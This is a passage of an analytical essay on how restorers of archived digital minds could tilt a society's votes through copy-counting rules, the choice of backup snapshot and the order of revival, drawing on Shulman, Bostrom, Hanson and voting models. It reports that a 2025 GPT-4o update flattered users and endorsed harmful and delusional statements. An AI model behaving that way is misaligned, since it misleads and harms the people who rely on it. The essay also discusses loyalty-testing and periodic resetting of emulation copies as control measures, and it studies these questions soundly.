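One argument is that giving everyone an equal vote works partly because new voters are slow and expensive to make. Raising a child takes about eighteen years, and the child may vote against her parents. If someone could make loyal voters for only the price of the hardware they run on, elections would go to whoever could buy the most hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that humans would also change their constitutions if they could duplicate themselves, so that nobody could win by paying for the most "voting-clones".

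Copying minds would be a poor way to win elections if the copies' political views soon diverged. But the copies would only need to stay loyal through the first few votes, which in a restored society could include the vote on the constitution.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two minds which differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them. Such a limit may be unfair to the copies, who committed no offence. If a restoration made copies illegally, the restorers would be at fault, but they might keep their own votes.

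### Rules for counting copies

The simplest change is to give each lineage one vote. A mind with 5,001 copies would have one of 5,000 votes, and running more copies would not get it any more. But those copies, half the population, would then have only 0.02% of the votes, and they would need a way to settle disagreements among themselves. If the two Ruths from the earlier example (the teacher and the politician) get half a vote each and disagree about B, their votes cancel out, and Ruth has less say than someone who was never copied. If the majority decides how a lineage votes, up to half of the lineage has no say.

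Counting votes per lineage protects a society against copying, but not against a biased choice of whom to revive. Restorers could still get their way by filling all 10,000 places with different supporters of B.

The rule also depends on reliable records of who descends from whom. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses how online voting can exclude Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake identities. It also says that people should be able to rebuild their digital personhood from scratch after losing their documents or even their memory. A restored society would find it hard to do both, because if the fire destroyed the records, someone who had lost her papers would be hard to distinguish from a copy hiding her origin. AI systems add another problem, because developers make many variants from one set of weights. If all the variants count as one lineage,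 thousands of quite different systems share a vote, but if any edit starts a new lineage, developers can create new voters by making trivial edits.

Another rule divides the original's vote among the copies. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility, and a commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion thread on democracy in a world of copied minds, says its appeal is that total voting power stays fixed. If copies start with their original's opinions, the political balance changes only when somebody changes their mind. Another commenter asks what happens if someone makes 100 clones and divides everything, including the guaranteed minimum income. A hundredth of that income might be too little to live on. But a society could divide the vote and still give every running mind enough hardware to live.

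The thread also discusses withholding the vote until a copy has grown apart from the original, much as children wait eighteen years to vote. One objection is that people could design ems not to diverge, and that those ems would have an advantage. A minimum divergence requirement would be easy to cheat. If the government specified how copies had to differ, to make them vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

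A voter's weight could also fall the more she resembles other voters. In one version, each voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of her similarities to everyone, including a similarity of 1 to herself. If 200 exact copies resemble nobody else, each has a weight of 1/200 and the lineage has one vote in total. This rule doesn't require a register of descent, because it compares the minds themselves.

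The obvious way for a lineage to cheat is to vary the parts of its copies' minds that don't affect how they vote, such as favourite colours, hobbies and childhood memories. Under this formula, modest changes don't help much. If the copies' similarity falls to 0.5, the lineage gets about two votes, and if it falls to 0.1, about 9.6.

The same formula also gives too little weight to separate people who happen to be alike. Suppose 5,000 members of a religious community grew up together and have a similarity of 0.1 to one another. Each gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.1), so together they have about ten votes, hardly more than the 200 disguised copies have. A designer could ignore low similarities, but anyone who knew the cut-off could make copies that fell just below it. Comparing minds this closely would also require someone to inspect every one.

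A compromise might give each lineage votes in proportion to the square root of its size, the formula Penrose proposed for countries in a world assembly. A lineage of 200 copies would then have about 14 votes. Plurality notes that weighted voting is already common where equal votes would be inappropriate, as with one vote per share in companies or votes based on population in federations. But Penrose assumed that the people within each country voted independently, which fresh copies don't do. A lineage of 200 could also gain votes by posing as two lineages of 100, which would have 20 votes between them.

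The alternative is to restrict copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas of reproductive permits, or a bond large enough to meet the needs of the new minds. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* thinks that limits would produce either a mass of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underground that the government brutally represses. Either outcome is more likely in a large economy with private hardware than in the first weeks after a disaster, when a few people control all the machines. In those weeks, inspectors who didn't answer to the people making the copies could count them fairly easily. Limits would make the workforce less skilled, though, with, for example, 300 different engineers in place of 300 copies of the best one.

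Somebody has to choose among these rules, and the society can't do so neutrally by voting. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, separates three decisions that any system for combining people's values requires: who counts, how to find out what they value, and how to combine the answers. Baum argues that using society's combined values to make these decisions is circular, because the decisions determine what the combined values are. In the population where one lineage has 5,001 copies, that lineage could keep one vote per mind if the vote on the counting rule used that rule, and the other 4,999 could keep one vote per lineage if the vote used that rule instead. People could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a rule before the disaster, when nobody knows whose copies will be running.

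### Power without extra votes

Even a perfect voting rule would leave copies with other kinds of influence, such as the advantage of running faster. Age of Em expects ems to run at speeds from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to their speed, with bosses and software engineers running faster than other workers. If a restored society debates its constitution for a week, a mind running at 100 times the normal speed has 700 subjective days to prepare. She can read every proposal and draft a reply to each objection before most people finish the first document.

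Hanson thinks that one vote per em would fail because of these differences but that weighting votes by speed might work. One argument for weighting, from a commenter in *Ideas wanted*, is that a four-year term lasts 40 subjective years for someone running ten times as fast. Because the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, however, this amounts to one vote per unit of hardware. It removes the advantage of making copies, since ten minds at normal speed get as many votes in total as one mind at ten times that speed. But whoever allocates the hardware also allocates the votes, and a retired mind running at a thousandth of normal speed would have a thousandth of a vote.

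Jobs are another source of power. If 50 copies of Ruth teach in the new schools and share a single vote, they may still teach most of the new minds, in the same style and with the same ideas about which historical events deserve attention. If three copies of one engineer sit on the nine-member board that admits new minds, one person's opinions decide a third of its votes. A society that wants to limit lineages would therefore have to calculate the effective number within each profession and committee as well as in the whole population.

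Outsiders can also gain influence through a large lineage. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use it on the whole lineage. A campaigner who learned how to change one copy's mind would have a good chance of persuading all 5,001. In a varied population, the same argument might persuade some people and annoy others.

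Small groups can sometimes change a whole community's habits without a vote, as long as they refuse to compromise. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* by putting 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. The software repeatedly paired members and showed them a picture of a face, and the pair earned money if both suggested the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. Most of the group switched to the new name when confederates made up at least 25% of it, but the old name survived when they made up less.

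A quarter of a restored society of 10,000 is 2,500 minds. But people pick up many habits from the few others they deal with every day, and in a workplace of 20, five copies would be enough. Two hundred copies could make up a quarter of 40 such workplaces and work alongside 600 other minds. Copies of a stubborn mind would fit the confederates' role well. Repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies from the same saved state, as Shulman proposes, would prevent their colleagues from gradually winning them over.

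The experiment is better evidence about conventions than about political beliefs. Nobody had reason to prefer one name to another, and the payments rewarded agreement on any name. A rule about how to run meetings might change in the same way, but someone who opposes pooling computing power because she fears losing her own share would probably hold out much longer.

### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can already study populations of digital copies by letting many instances of one language model interact. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) adapted the naming game for such groups in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They used four models from Meta and Anthropic and groups of 24 to 200 agents. The agents played in pairs, each picking a letter from a shared list, and received a reward if they matched and a penalty if they differed. They remembered only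 their own recent rounds, and the researchers didn't tell them they belonged to a larger group.

The groups still settled on common conventions. In some cases they favoured a particular letter even though agents tested alone had shown no preference for it. Restorers who carefully interviewed one copy might therefore fail to predict what a thousand copies would come to prefer together.

The researchers also added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, depending partly on how strongly the group favoured the existing convention. The quarter that was enough with human volunteers is therefore not a general rule for digital minds. Newer models have since replaced all four, and because models from roughly the same period differed so much, these thresholds may not hold for their successors.

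Cooperation also varied between models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Twelve agents played a game in which an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. Everyone did better if all gave, but each agent could gain by keeping its own resources. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When the researchers let agents spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to earn even more.

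The results also differed between runs of the same model. All the agents in a group had the same weights, so their effective number of lineages was one, but small random differences early on led some groups to cooperate much more than others. If human emulations behave similarly, reviving the same copies twice could produce a generous society one time and a selfish one the next.

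## Choosing the snapshot from which a mind is revived

Most of the examples so far gave each archived mind a single snapshot. A backup service that ran for decades would hold many snapshots of each person, and people's opinions change between backups. Even if restorers revived everyone in the archive, ran one copy of each person and gave each copy one vote, they could still decide a close question by choosing which snapshot of each person to revive.

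### Twenty versions of everyone

Suppose the society has rebuilt enough hardware to run all one million minds, and the archive holds 20 yearly snapshots of each. Positions still follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and minds above 0.25 still support B. But part of the spread now comes from change within each life. Each mind has its own long-run average, and its snapshots scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

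Restorers who picked a snapshot at random for each mind would still get 40% support for B. If they picked each mind's snapshot most favourable to B, they would be taking the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A mind's snapshots have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average position would rise by 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93. The long-run averages have a variance of 0.75 and the chosen snapshots add about 0.07, so the revived positions would have a standard deviation of √0.82, or about 0.91. The threshold of 0.25 would then be (0.93 − 0.25) / 0.91 = 0.75 standard deviations below the average, and about 77% of the population would support B.

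Restorers who opposed B could revive each mind from the snapshot least favourable to B, which would cut B's support to about 10%. Both populations would contain the same million people, each with opinions they once held.

| Snapshots of each mind | Rise in average position | Support for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 77% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 87% |

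Two snapshots of each person are enough to give B a narrow majority.

In the Price equation, this whole shift falls under the transmission term. Every mind gets one copy, so the covariance between a mind's number of copies and its position is zero, but the copies differ from their originals' most recent states. An inspector checking the list of names for omissions would find nothing wrong. The revived minds wouldn't notice the shift either, because someone who wakes from the year-7 snapshot has no memory of what she came to think in year 8.

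The restorers could also combine this method with selecting which minds to revive. In the earlier example, reviving the top 1% by opinion gave an average position of 2.67. If they instead ranked the minds by their most favourable snapshots and revived the top 1% from those snapshots, the average would be about 0.93 + 2.67 × 0.91, or roughly 3.4.

These figures are too high for most real archives because they treat the 20 snapshots as independent draws, whereas someone who favours B one March will usually still favour it the next. If each mind instead drifts steadily in one direction at its own pace, the snapshot most favourable to B is always the first or the last. With the same variation between snapshots as before, the distance from the middle of a mind's record to either end has a standard deviation of about 0.82. This distance follows a bell curve, so its average size is 0.80 times its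 standard deviation. The average position therefore rises by 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.66, and B gets about 65%.

### How much adults change

Whether restorers could do this with real people depends on how much adults' opinions change. Sociologists study this with panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 attitudes and behaviours from the US General Social Survey, using panels in which each person was interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

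They compared two accounts of how people answer. If people keep updating their views, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it reflects any change since the first. If people have settled views and their answers only vary around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

The results were mixed but fit the settled account better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or came from errors in answering. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviours such as churchgoing and party membership. A restorer who wanted to change someone's politics would therefore do better with a snapshot from her twenties than one from her fifties.

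But four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels and found that adults change lastingly on most questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) found that the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. At that rate, a mind's first and last snapshots in a 40-year archive would be 0.28 standard deviations apart. If half the minds had moved towards B and half away from it, choosing whichever of each mind's two snapshots was closer to B would raise the average by only 0.14. Support for B would reach about 46%, so B would lose.

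Edelmann and colleagues' own estimates leave the restorers more room. They took 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and separated stable differences between people from lasting change within people. Lasting change accounted for 9.4% of the combined variation on the median question and at most 26% on any question. The running example assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 within a life, or 25% of the variation (0.5²), which is close to that maximum. For the median question, the standard deviation within a life would be √0.094, or 0.31. With steady drift, that would raise the average position by about 0.40 and give B about 56%.

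The two estimates differ a lot, perhaps partly because an average of 0.07 can hide larger movements in opposite directions. Both could also be too low for a lifelong archive, since the surveys cover only part of adult life. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last round of interviews, the share due to change usually fell, which suggests that longer records would contain more change.

People changed most on questions about confidence in particular leaders or parties, satisfaction with life and personal finances. Religious identity, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties hardly changed. By choosing snapshots, restorers could probably change a population's trust in its government more than its belief in free speech. The effect would also vary with education. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, change accounted for less of the variation among college graduates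 than among other people.

Some of the variation in people's answers is temporary. Edelmann and colleagues attribute between 22% and 37% of the total on most questions to temporary swings and errors combined. A snapshot would preserve a temporary swing, because it is a complete record of one moment. Restorers might choose the week in which a man was frightened by a burglary and wanted more police. If his views are otherwise settled, he would soon return to his usual opinion. The 0.93 shift in the running example is also mostly temporary, because its snapshots scatter around a fixed average, while the shift from steady drift would be more likely to last. Even a temporary shift can matter, though, because two weeks is long enough for a majority to pass a constitution.

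If adults mostly keep their opinions, societies must change largely because young people with different views replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a law against interracial marriage, which more than 40% of American adults supported in the 1972 General Social Survey. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey's results broadly favour the view that this sort of change comes from generational turnover, although some people do change their minds.

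Restorers can't return people to views they never held, but they can shift a society's overall views back by reviving only the people who belonged to it at an earlier date. Suppose half of today's minds belong to an older generation and half to a younger one, and 40% of the older generation and 10% of the younger support some law. Overall support is 25%. If restorers revive only the minds that were running thirty years ago, before the younger generation arrived, support returns to 40% even if no individual has ever changed her mind.

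### A rollback in 2025

Developers can change an AI system far faster than adults change their politics. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

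OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon reach paying users, in a message reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Neowin reports 500 million active users. One company's choice between two saved versions changed, within days, how a system behaved towards more people than live in the United States.

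OpenAI chose the older version of GPT‑4o for its conduct, which *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes as "more balanced behavior." Few people would object to that reason. But a company that preferred the flattering version could have used the same method just as easily, and users had no vote on the choice. The case differs from restoring a person because the developer had deliberately altered the system between the two versions, and nobody lost years of memories in the rollback.

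### Before or after the catastrophe

Any human snapshot also records what its owner had lived through by the time it was made. If the catastrophe was sudden, like the fire in Ruth's data centre, every snapshot predates it. But if a war lasted for years while people kept making backups, the restorers would have to choose between people who remember the war and people who don't.

Surviving a war seems to make people more cooperative, at least with their own group. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reviewed this research in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* and reanalysed the data from 16 of the studies. Much of the research comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war killed more than 50,000 civilians between 1991 and 2002. Bellows and Miguel surveyed over 10,000 households there and found that 44% had lost a member. People from households that had suffered violence were more likely than others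 to attend community meetings, by 6.5 percentage points, and to vote, by 2.6 points.

Eight years after the violence, another team had people in Sierra Leone divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. Direct victims were 23 percentage points less likely than non-victims to choose selfishly when the other person came from their own village, but they were no more generous than non-victims to people from a distant village. Similarly, young street footballers who had seen more of the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards.

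In Tajikistan, by contrast, where the civil war often set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced violence trusted others from their own village less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. Across 35 countries, mostly in Europe and the former Soviet Union, people from families hurt by war took more part in community groups and political parties but trusted central government less.

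Bauer and colleagues found that the effects did not fade with time and were similar for victims and perpetrators. They are cautious about causation, because attackers may single out leading families who were already active in village life. They also call the preference for one's own group somewhat speculative, since few studies measured behaviour towards outsiders consistently. All of this research compares people who suffered more with people who suffered less in the same society. A restoration could produce a society in which everyone remembers the war, or one in which nobody does, and the studies provide no direct evidence about either.

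Still, they suggest that a restorer would face a trade-off. Minds from the end of the war would probably turn up to meetings and look after their neighbourhoods, which a society in ruins badly needs, but they might refuse to share a data centre with the other side. Minds from before the war would have less reason to hate each other, but they would lack the experience that made the survivors cooperate, and they might rebuild the arrangements that led to the fighting.

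They also wouldn't remember who started the war. They could find out from surviving records, but the people who control the archive may also control the records, and no witness could contradict them. A faction that caused the war could restore everyone from snapshots taken the year before it began and then write its history.

The restorers could make this worse by using different dates for different groups. Suppose the northern half of a society backed up every night until the end, and the southern half lost its backup service in the first week of fighting. If the restorers revived each mind from its latest snapshot, which sounds fair, the northerners would fully remember what the southerners did. The southerners would remember nothing either side did after that first week, and would face accusations they could not answer.

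### Whether an old backup is the same person

Those accusations raise the question of whether the revived southerners are the people who did these things. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) approaches this question by imagining Shriya, an AI person with humanlike emotions who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from her March backup. It feels to her as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has lost five months of memories and will have to retake her knitting course.

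If a woman dies and is revived from a recent backup, her loss seems closer to amnesia than to death. If her last backup was ten years old, she loses more, and if it was made when she was five, the revived child would probably grow into a very different adult. Schwitzgebel concludes that "same person" and "death" would become matters of degree, and that people would need new words and customs for them.

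Responsibility for promises and crimes also becomes a matter of degree. If Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, perhaps the Shriya restored from a March backup should give them, but one restored from five years earlier may not have to. If the original Shriya committed a crime in July, the restored one can point out that a copy woken in March would not be guilty of it, and that she differs from that copy only in having been woken later. A commenter on the essay replies that people who didn't mind returning to an earlier state could exploit this rule by backing themselves up, committing a crime and then restoring the backup to escape guilt.

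That reply is especially strong after a catastrophe. The people who caused it may have backups from the day before, with the same temperament and possibly the same plans. Restoring them without punishment seems to invite them to try again, but any punishment would be for something they don't remember and, on one view, haven't done.

If identity is a matter of degree, choosing snapshots for their opinions harms the people revived, even if everyone is revived. In the running example with 20 yearly snapshots, the most favourable one is equally likely to be any of the 20, so it is on average 9.5 years older than the latest. Steady drift gives the same average, because half the minds lose 19 years and the other half lose none. Across a million people, the restorers would erase about 9.5 million years of experience to gain a majority, and some people would have no memory of their children.

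### Copying the best moment

The snapshots discussed so far are a by-product of ordinary backups. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes groups that would take snapshots deliberately and run mostly copies of the best ones.

Shulman starts by noting that people are more productive at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted. An emulation could save its state often and identify the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it do the task, delete it and use the hardware for the next copy. For a longer job, the owner would let the copy learn what it needed and then take a new snapshot. He thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour.

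Owners could improve the snapshot as well as choose it. They could educate thousands or millions of copies of one mind in different ways, keep the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, and discard the many copies this would damage.

Shulman then applies the same procedure to loyalty. An organisation can find out what its future staff will be like by giving a few copies exhaustive psychological tests, staging situations in which they would gain from disloyalty, and inspecting their software directly. Once it has found a state it trusts, it makes as many copies as it needs. Their values might drift with experience, so each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before it has changed much, and replaced with a fresh copy of the same snapshot.

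The restorers in the running example could only choose among snapshots already in the archive. With this procedure and spare hardware, they could make new ones. If different experiences made a mind's position vary with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 variants would be about 3.24 × 0.5 = 1.62 above that mind's average, compared with 0.93 for the best of 20.

Selective restoration works only if the copies accept deletion, and Shulman gives several reasons why some would. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than personal identity. On such a view, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's snapshot might be no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards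 the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Other minds might care about their own survival and still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country.

Competition would then favor self-sacrificing groups. As long as renting hardware costs less than a skilled emulation can earn, people will make more copies, until wages fall to the price of the hardware. At that point even a modest advantage would let self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else. Countries that banned such groups would fall behind those that allowed them. Self-sacrificing populations would also be more dangerous in war, because they could accept losing 90% of their members in a retaliatory strike if they expected to replace them afterwards.

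Shulman lists very different uses for this kind of stability. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted snapshot, perhaps as many as one for every other resident. These officials could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, but they could also maintain a permanent tyranny. Rival states might send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved snapshot, so they could report violations without taking home military secrets. Shulman advises choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that whatever groups they later form have benevolent values.

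The panel studies give a rough idea of how often an organisation would have to replace its copies. A human-like mind that drifted by 0.07 standard deviations every ten years would drift only 0.007 in a year, but at 100 times normal speed it would live through ten years in about 37 days. Police work in a ruined society may also change people faster than ordinary life does in the countries studied, so the organisation could have to replace its copies much more often.

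### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson doubts that shared values lead to joint action, and he also objects on economic grounds to running everything from one snapshot. The copy with the best average performance across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he warns that an organisation that keeps returning to one template could innovate much less.

He doubts that values sit in a separate part of the mind that an owner could hold fixed. If they are mixed up with everything else, they will change as each part adapts to its own circumstances, and detecting and removing the differences could be expensive. He is also sceptical about increasing loyalty much further. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped humans to fit into loyal teams, so any further gain would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

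Above all, he thinks most of the benefits can be had more easily through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. That would take some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to get total devotion to a group. He concedes that a labour market of emulations would have teams of identical, intensively trained workers who would find it a little easier to agree, but he sees no reason for this to grow into coordination across a whole civilisation.

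Hanson's case is strong for an economy with many competing owners and working courts, but a restoration may have neither. If a single group of restorers controls all the surviving machines, no competitor can overtake it when it innovates slowly, and it could decide that a loyal police force is worth having even if the police never learn anything. Contracts and property rights also need someone to enforce them, and in the first weeks only the restorers could do so. Hanson's doubts about whether anyone can hold a mind's values fixed apply in both settings, because restorers would face the same difficulty.

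### Letting earlier selves judge later ones

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest using snapshots to protect people from changes to their minds. They expect it to become much easier to change what a digital mind wants, by persuasion or by editing its software. Someone might alter her own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and might then want to keep the new ones. Employers, political movements or friends could press her to become more loyal to them, and governments could force her to. Asking the altered person whether she is content would not help, because she would say yes.

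They therefore suggest that an earlier saved state could observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. Suppose the year-10 Ruth who went into politics had edited herself to feel complete loyalty to her party. The archive could wake the Ruth of year 5, show her how the politician now lives and votes, and let her decide whether the edit should stand. After a catastrophe, restorers could do the same on a larger scale. If a government had edited a million minds to support it, reviving them from snapshots taken before the edits would give them back their own opinions, and the large change in the population's values would be a reason to do it.

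An earlier self with a veto would sometimes block improvements. A man who supported a ban on interracial marriage at 20 and rejected it at 50 would not want his younger self to decide which view he keeps. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal covers only modifications of the mind, not ordinary learning, but persuasion by a very capable AI could count as either. They also advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. An earlier self's veto could itself be a permanent choice if nobody can appeal against it.

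Somebody also has to decide which earlier self to wake. If each of 20 snapshots had an independent 30% chance of vetoing an edit, the chance that at least one would veto it is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. An official who could interview all 20 before appointing one as the judge could almost always get the verdict he wanted, whether a veto or an approval. Real snapshots resemble each other, so he would have less choice, but still some. The owner of the mind could prevent this by choosing which snapshot will judge an edit before she makes it.

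## The order of revival and who admits the next minds

The last of the restorers' four choices is the order in which minds return. If a fixed timetable brought everyone back within a few years, the order would mostly determine who had a say in the early laws. But the minds that wake first, called the founders, may also decide who wakes next. The newcomers then vote on the group after them, so a founder who votes to admit a stranger is also choosing a future voter.

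Founders may hesitate to admit more minds even if they dislike no one. Dolmas and Huffman (2003), in *On the Political Economy of Immigration and Income Redistribution*, modelled a country whose citizens all want the same goods, own different amounts of capital and don't care about immigration for its own sake. Their views on how many people to admit still depend on whether they expect newcomers to vote, because new voters may raise taxes to fund spending that benefits themselves.

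In 1996 the economist Jess Benhabib studied how people vote on which immigrants to admit. In his model, workers gain from newcomers who bring capital, which raises wages, and owners of capital gain from newcomers who bring little besides their labour. The majority therefore favours whichever immigrants raise the income of the median voter, the one with half the voters on either side. These preferences can reverse if immigrants get political rights, since workers who admit many capital owners might lose their majority to them.

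### Clubs that elect their own members

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015), which first appeared in 1999, solves a general version of the problem. A finite number of people all want to belong to a club, and they join in a fixed order, so a club of size *x* always consists of the first *x* people in line. In each period the members choose the next period's club size by majority vote. Person *v* gets a payoff of *u*(*x*, *v*) in each period when the club has size *x*, and discounts each later period by a factor δ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for patient people.

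The critical assumption is that people further back in the line gain more from a larger club, or lose less, than people nearer the front. For any two sizes *x* > *x′* and any two people *v* > *v′*,

*u*(*x*, *v*) − *u*(*x′*, *v*) > *u*(*x*, *v′*) − *u*(*x′*, *v′*)

Roberts gives the example of the European Union's eastward growth. If every country wants to be near the centre of the Union, the more easterly members, which also join later, want to admit more countries to their east.

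The members know that future members will vote too. If a club of size *x* will choose size *y*(*x*) next, the value to person *v* of being at *x* is

*V*(*x*, *v*) = *u*(*x*, *v*) + δ*V*(*y*(*x*), *v*)

In equilibrium, no other size would beat *y*(*x*) in a majority vote among the members at *x*, if everyone expects later clubs to follow the same rule. Roberts proved that such a rule exists and that the club behaves as if its median member chose the next size. He also proved that a club only grows or only shrinks until it reaches a size where it stays. To see why, suppose a club shrank and then grew again. The median member of the shrunken club wanted it to grow. The median member of the original club stood further back in the line, so she wanted growth even more and would have voted to skip the shrinking.

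A club can stop changing size for two reasons. It may have reached the size its median member likes best, which Roberts calls an extrinsic steady state. In an intrinsic steady state, the median member would prefer another size but fears the further changes that would follow. In one of his examples, with numbers added, the median member of a club of 13 would like 12 members, and her loss in each period is the square of the difference between the club's size and 12. If the club stays at 13, she loses 1 in every period. If it drops to 12, she loses nothing at first, but the median member of the smaller club will cut it to 10, and from then on she loses 4 in every period. She therefore keeps the club at 13 if she gives the next period at least a quarter of the weight she gives this one.

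### A society that stops at 36

In an illustration with invented numbers, the million archived minds are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on one question, so each point on the scale holds 10,000 of them. The restorers revive those from 0 to 20 first, and the founders vote on how much further up the scale to go. If the running minds extend from 0 to *x*, a mind at *v* gets

6√*x* − |*v* − *x*/2|

The first term increases with the society's size because a larger society is richer. The second is the distance between the mind's own position and the society's median, *x*/2, which sets policy.

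The median founder stands at 10. Each extra point on the scale brings her 3/√*x* in wealth and moves policy half a point further from her. The gain and the loss are equal when √*x* = 6, so she prefers a society that extends to 36. At that size she gets 36 − 8 = 28, compared with 26.8 if the founders admit nobody and 20 if they admit everybody.

After that vote, the median member stands at 18 and already has the policy she likes best. She gets 36, and extending the society to 50 would give her only 42.4 − 7 = 35.4, so she votes to stop. The society keeps 640,000 minds in storage, and its median stays at 18, while the median of the whole archive is 50. If the 40% who favour policy B were the minds above 60 on this scale, none of them would be running.

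This can happen without any faction planning it. Nine in ten founders prefer to stop at 36, and the rest would go a little further. Disagreement begins once the society has reached 36, when the minds above 18 would like to admit more people. A proposal to extend the society to 40 would fail by only about 500 votes out of 360,000.

A larger benefit from growth changes the result completely. With 10 in place of 6 in the formula, the gain from another point equals the loss at √*x* = 10, so the founders vote to revive everyone. In general the society stops at the square of this factor. (Roberts's condition holds only in a weak form here, because minds far to one side of the median rank the options in the same way.)

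The factor is 6 in every row of the table, and the rows differ in who wakes first. Each society admits the nearest minds first, except in the last row, where a lottery also picks the later groups.

| First minds revived | Minds running in the end | Final median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 36 | 18 |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 36 | 18 |
| 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 25 |
| 80 to 100 | 64 to 100 | 82 |
| 40 to 60 | everyone | 50 |
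| 20% of the archive, by lottery | everyone | 50 |

The same archive and voting rule can produce a median of 18 or 82, depending on which end of the scale is revived first. Founders from the middle, or chosen by lottery, have no reason to stop, because admitting equal numbers from both sides makes them richer without moving the median. In the third row, a society that starts with half the archive admits nobody, because admitting minds from one more point on the scale would harm its median member more than it would benefit them. Reviving 500,000 minds from one side instead of 200,000 would therefore still leave the other side in storage.

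### Scarcity and slow growth

Each newcomer also needs hardware. Suppose all running minds share the same machines, so every extra point on the scale makes each of them worse off by 0.1. The median founder now stops when 3/√*x* = 0.6, at *x* = 25. The society keeps three-quarters of the archive in storage, and its median is 12.5. Founders are most likely to face this kind of loss right after a catastrophe, when they hold the first votes.

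New hardware and better software would raise the benefit of admitting people. If the factor in the formula grew from 6 by 2% a year, it would reach 10 after about 26 years, and by then the society would have voted to revive everyone. At 0.2% a year, this would take about 256 years. In the immigration model in *The dynamics of immigration policy with wealth-heterogeneous immigrants*, the number of people a majority admits can also depend strongly on how fast technology improves, and the economy can settle in more than one long-run state.

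Scarcity can also make members want fewer people than are already running. Roberts calls such clubs contractionist and gives trade unions and workers' cooperatives as examples. Each member prefers the smallest club that still includes her, so half of the members may vote out the other half. The fear of being voted out next time can stop them. In a restored society, the members voted out would go back into storage.

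### Voters who look further ahead

In the example above, foresight doesn't change the outcome, because the median founder wants to go to 36 and the society will stay there once it arrives. In other cases, voters who look ahead can stop a restoration that shortsighted voters would complete.

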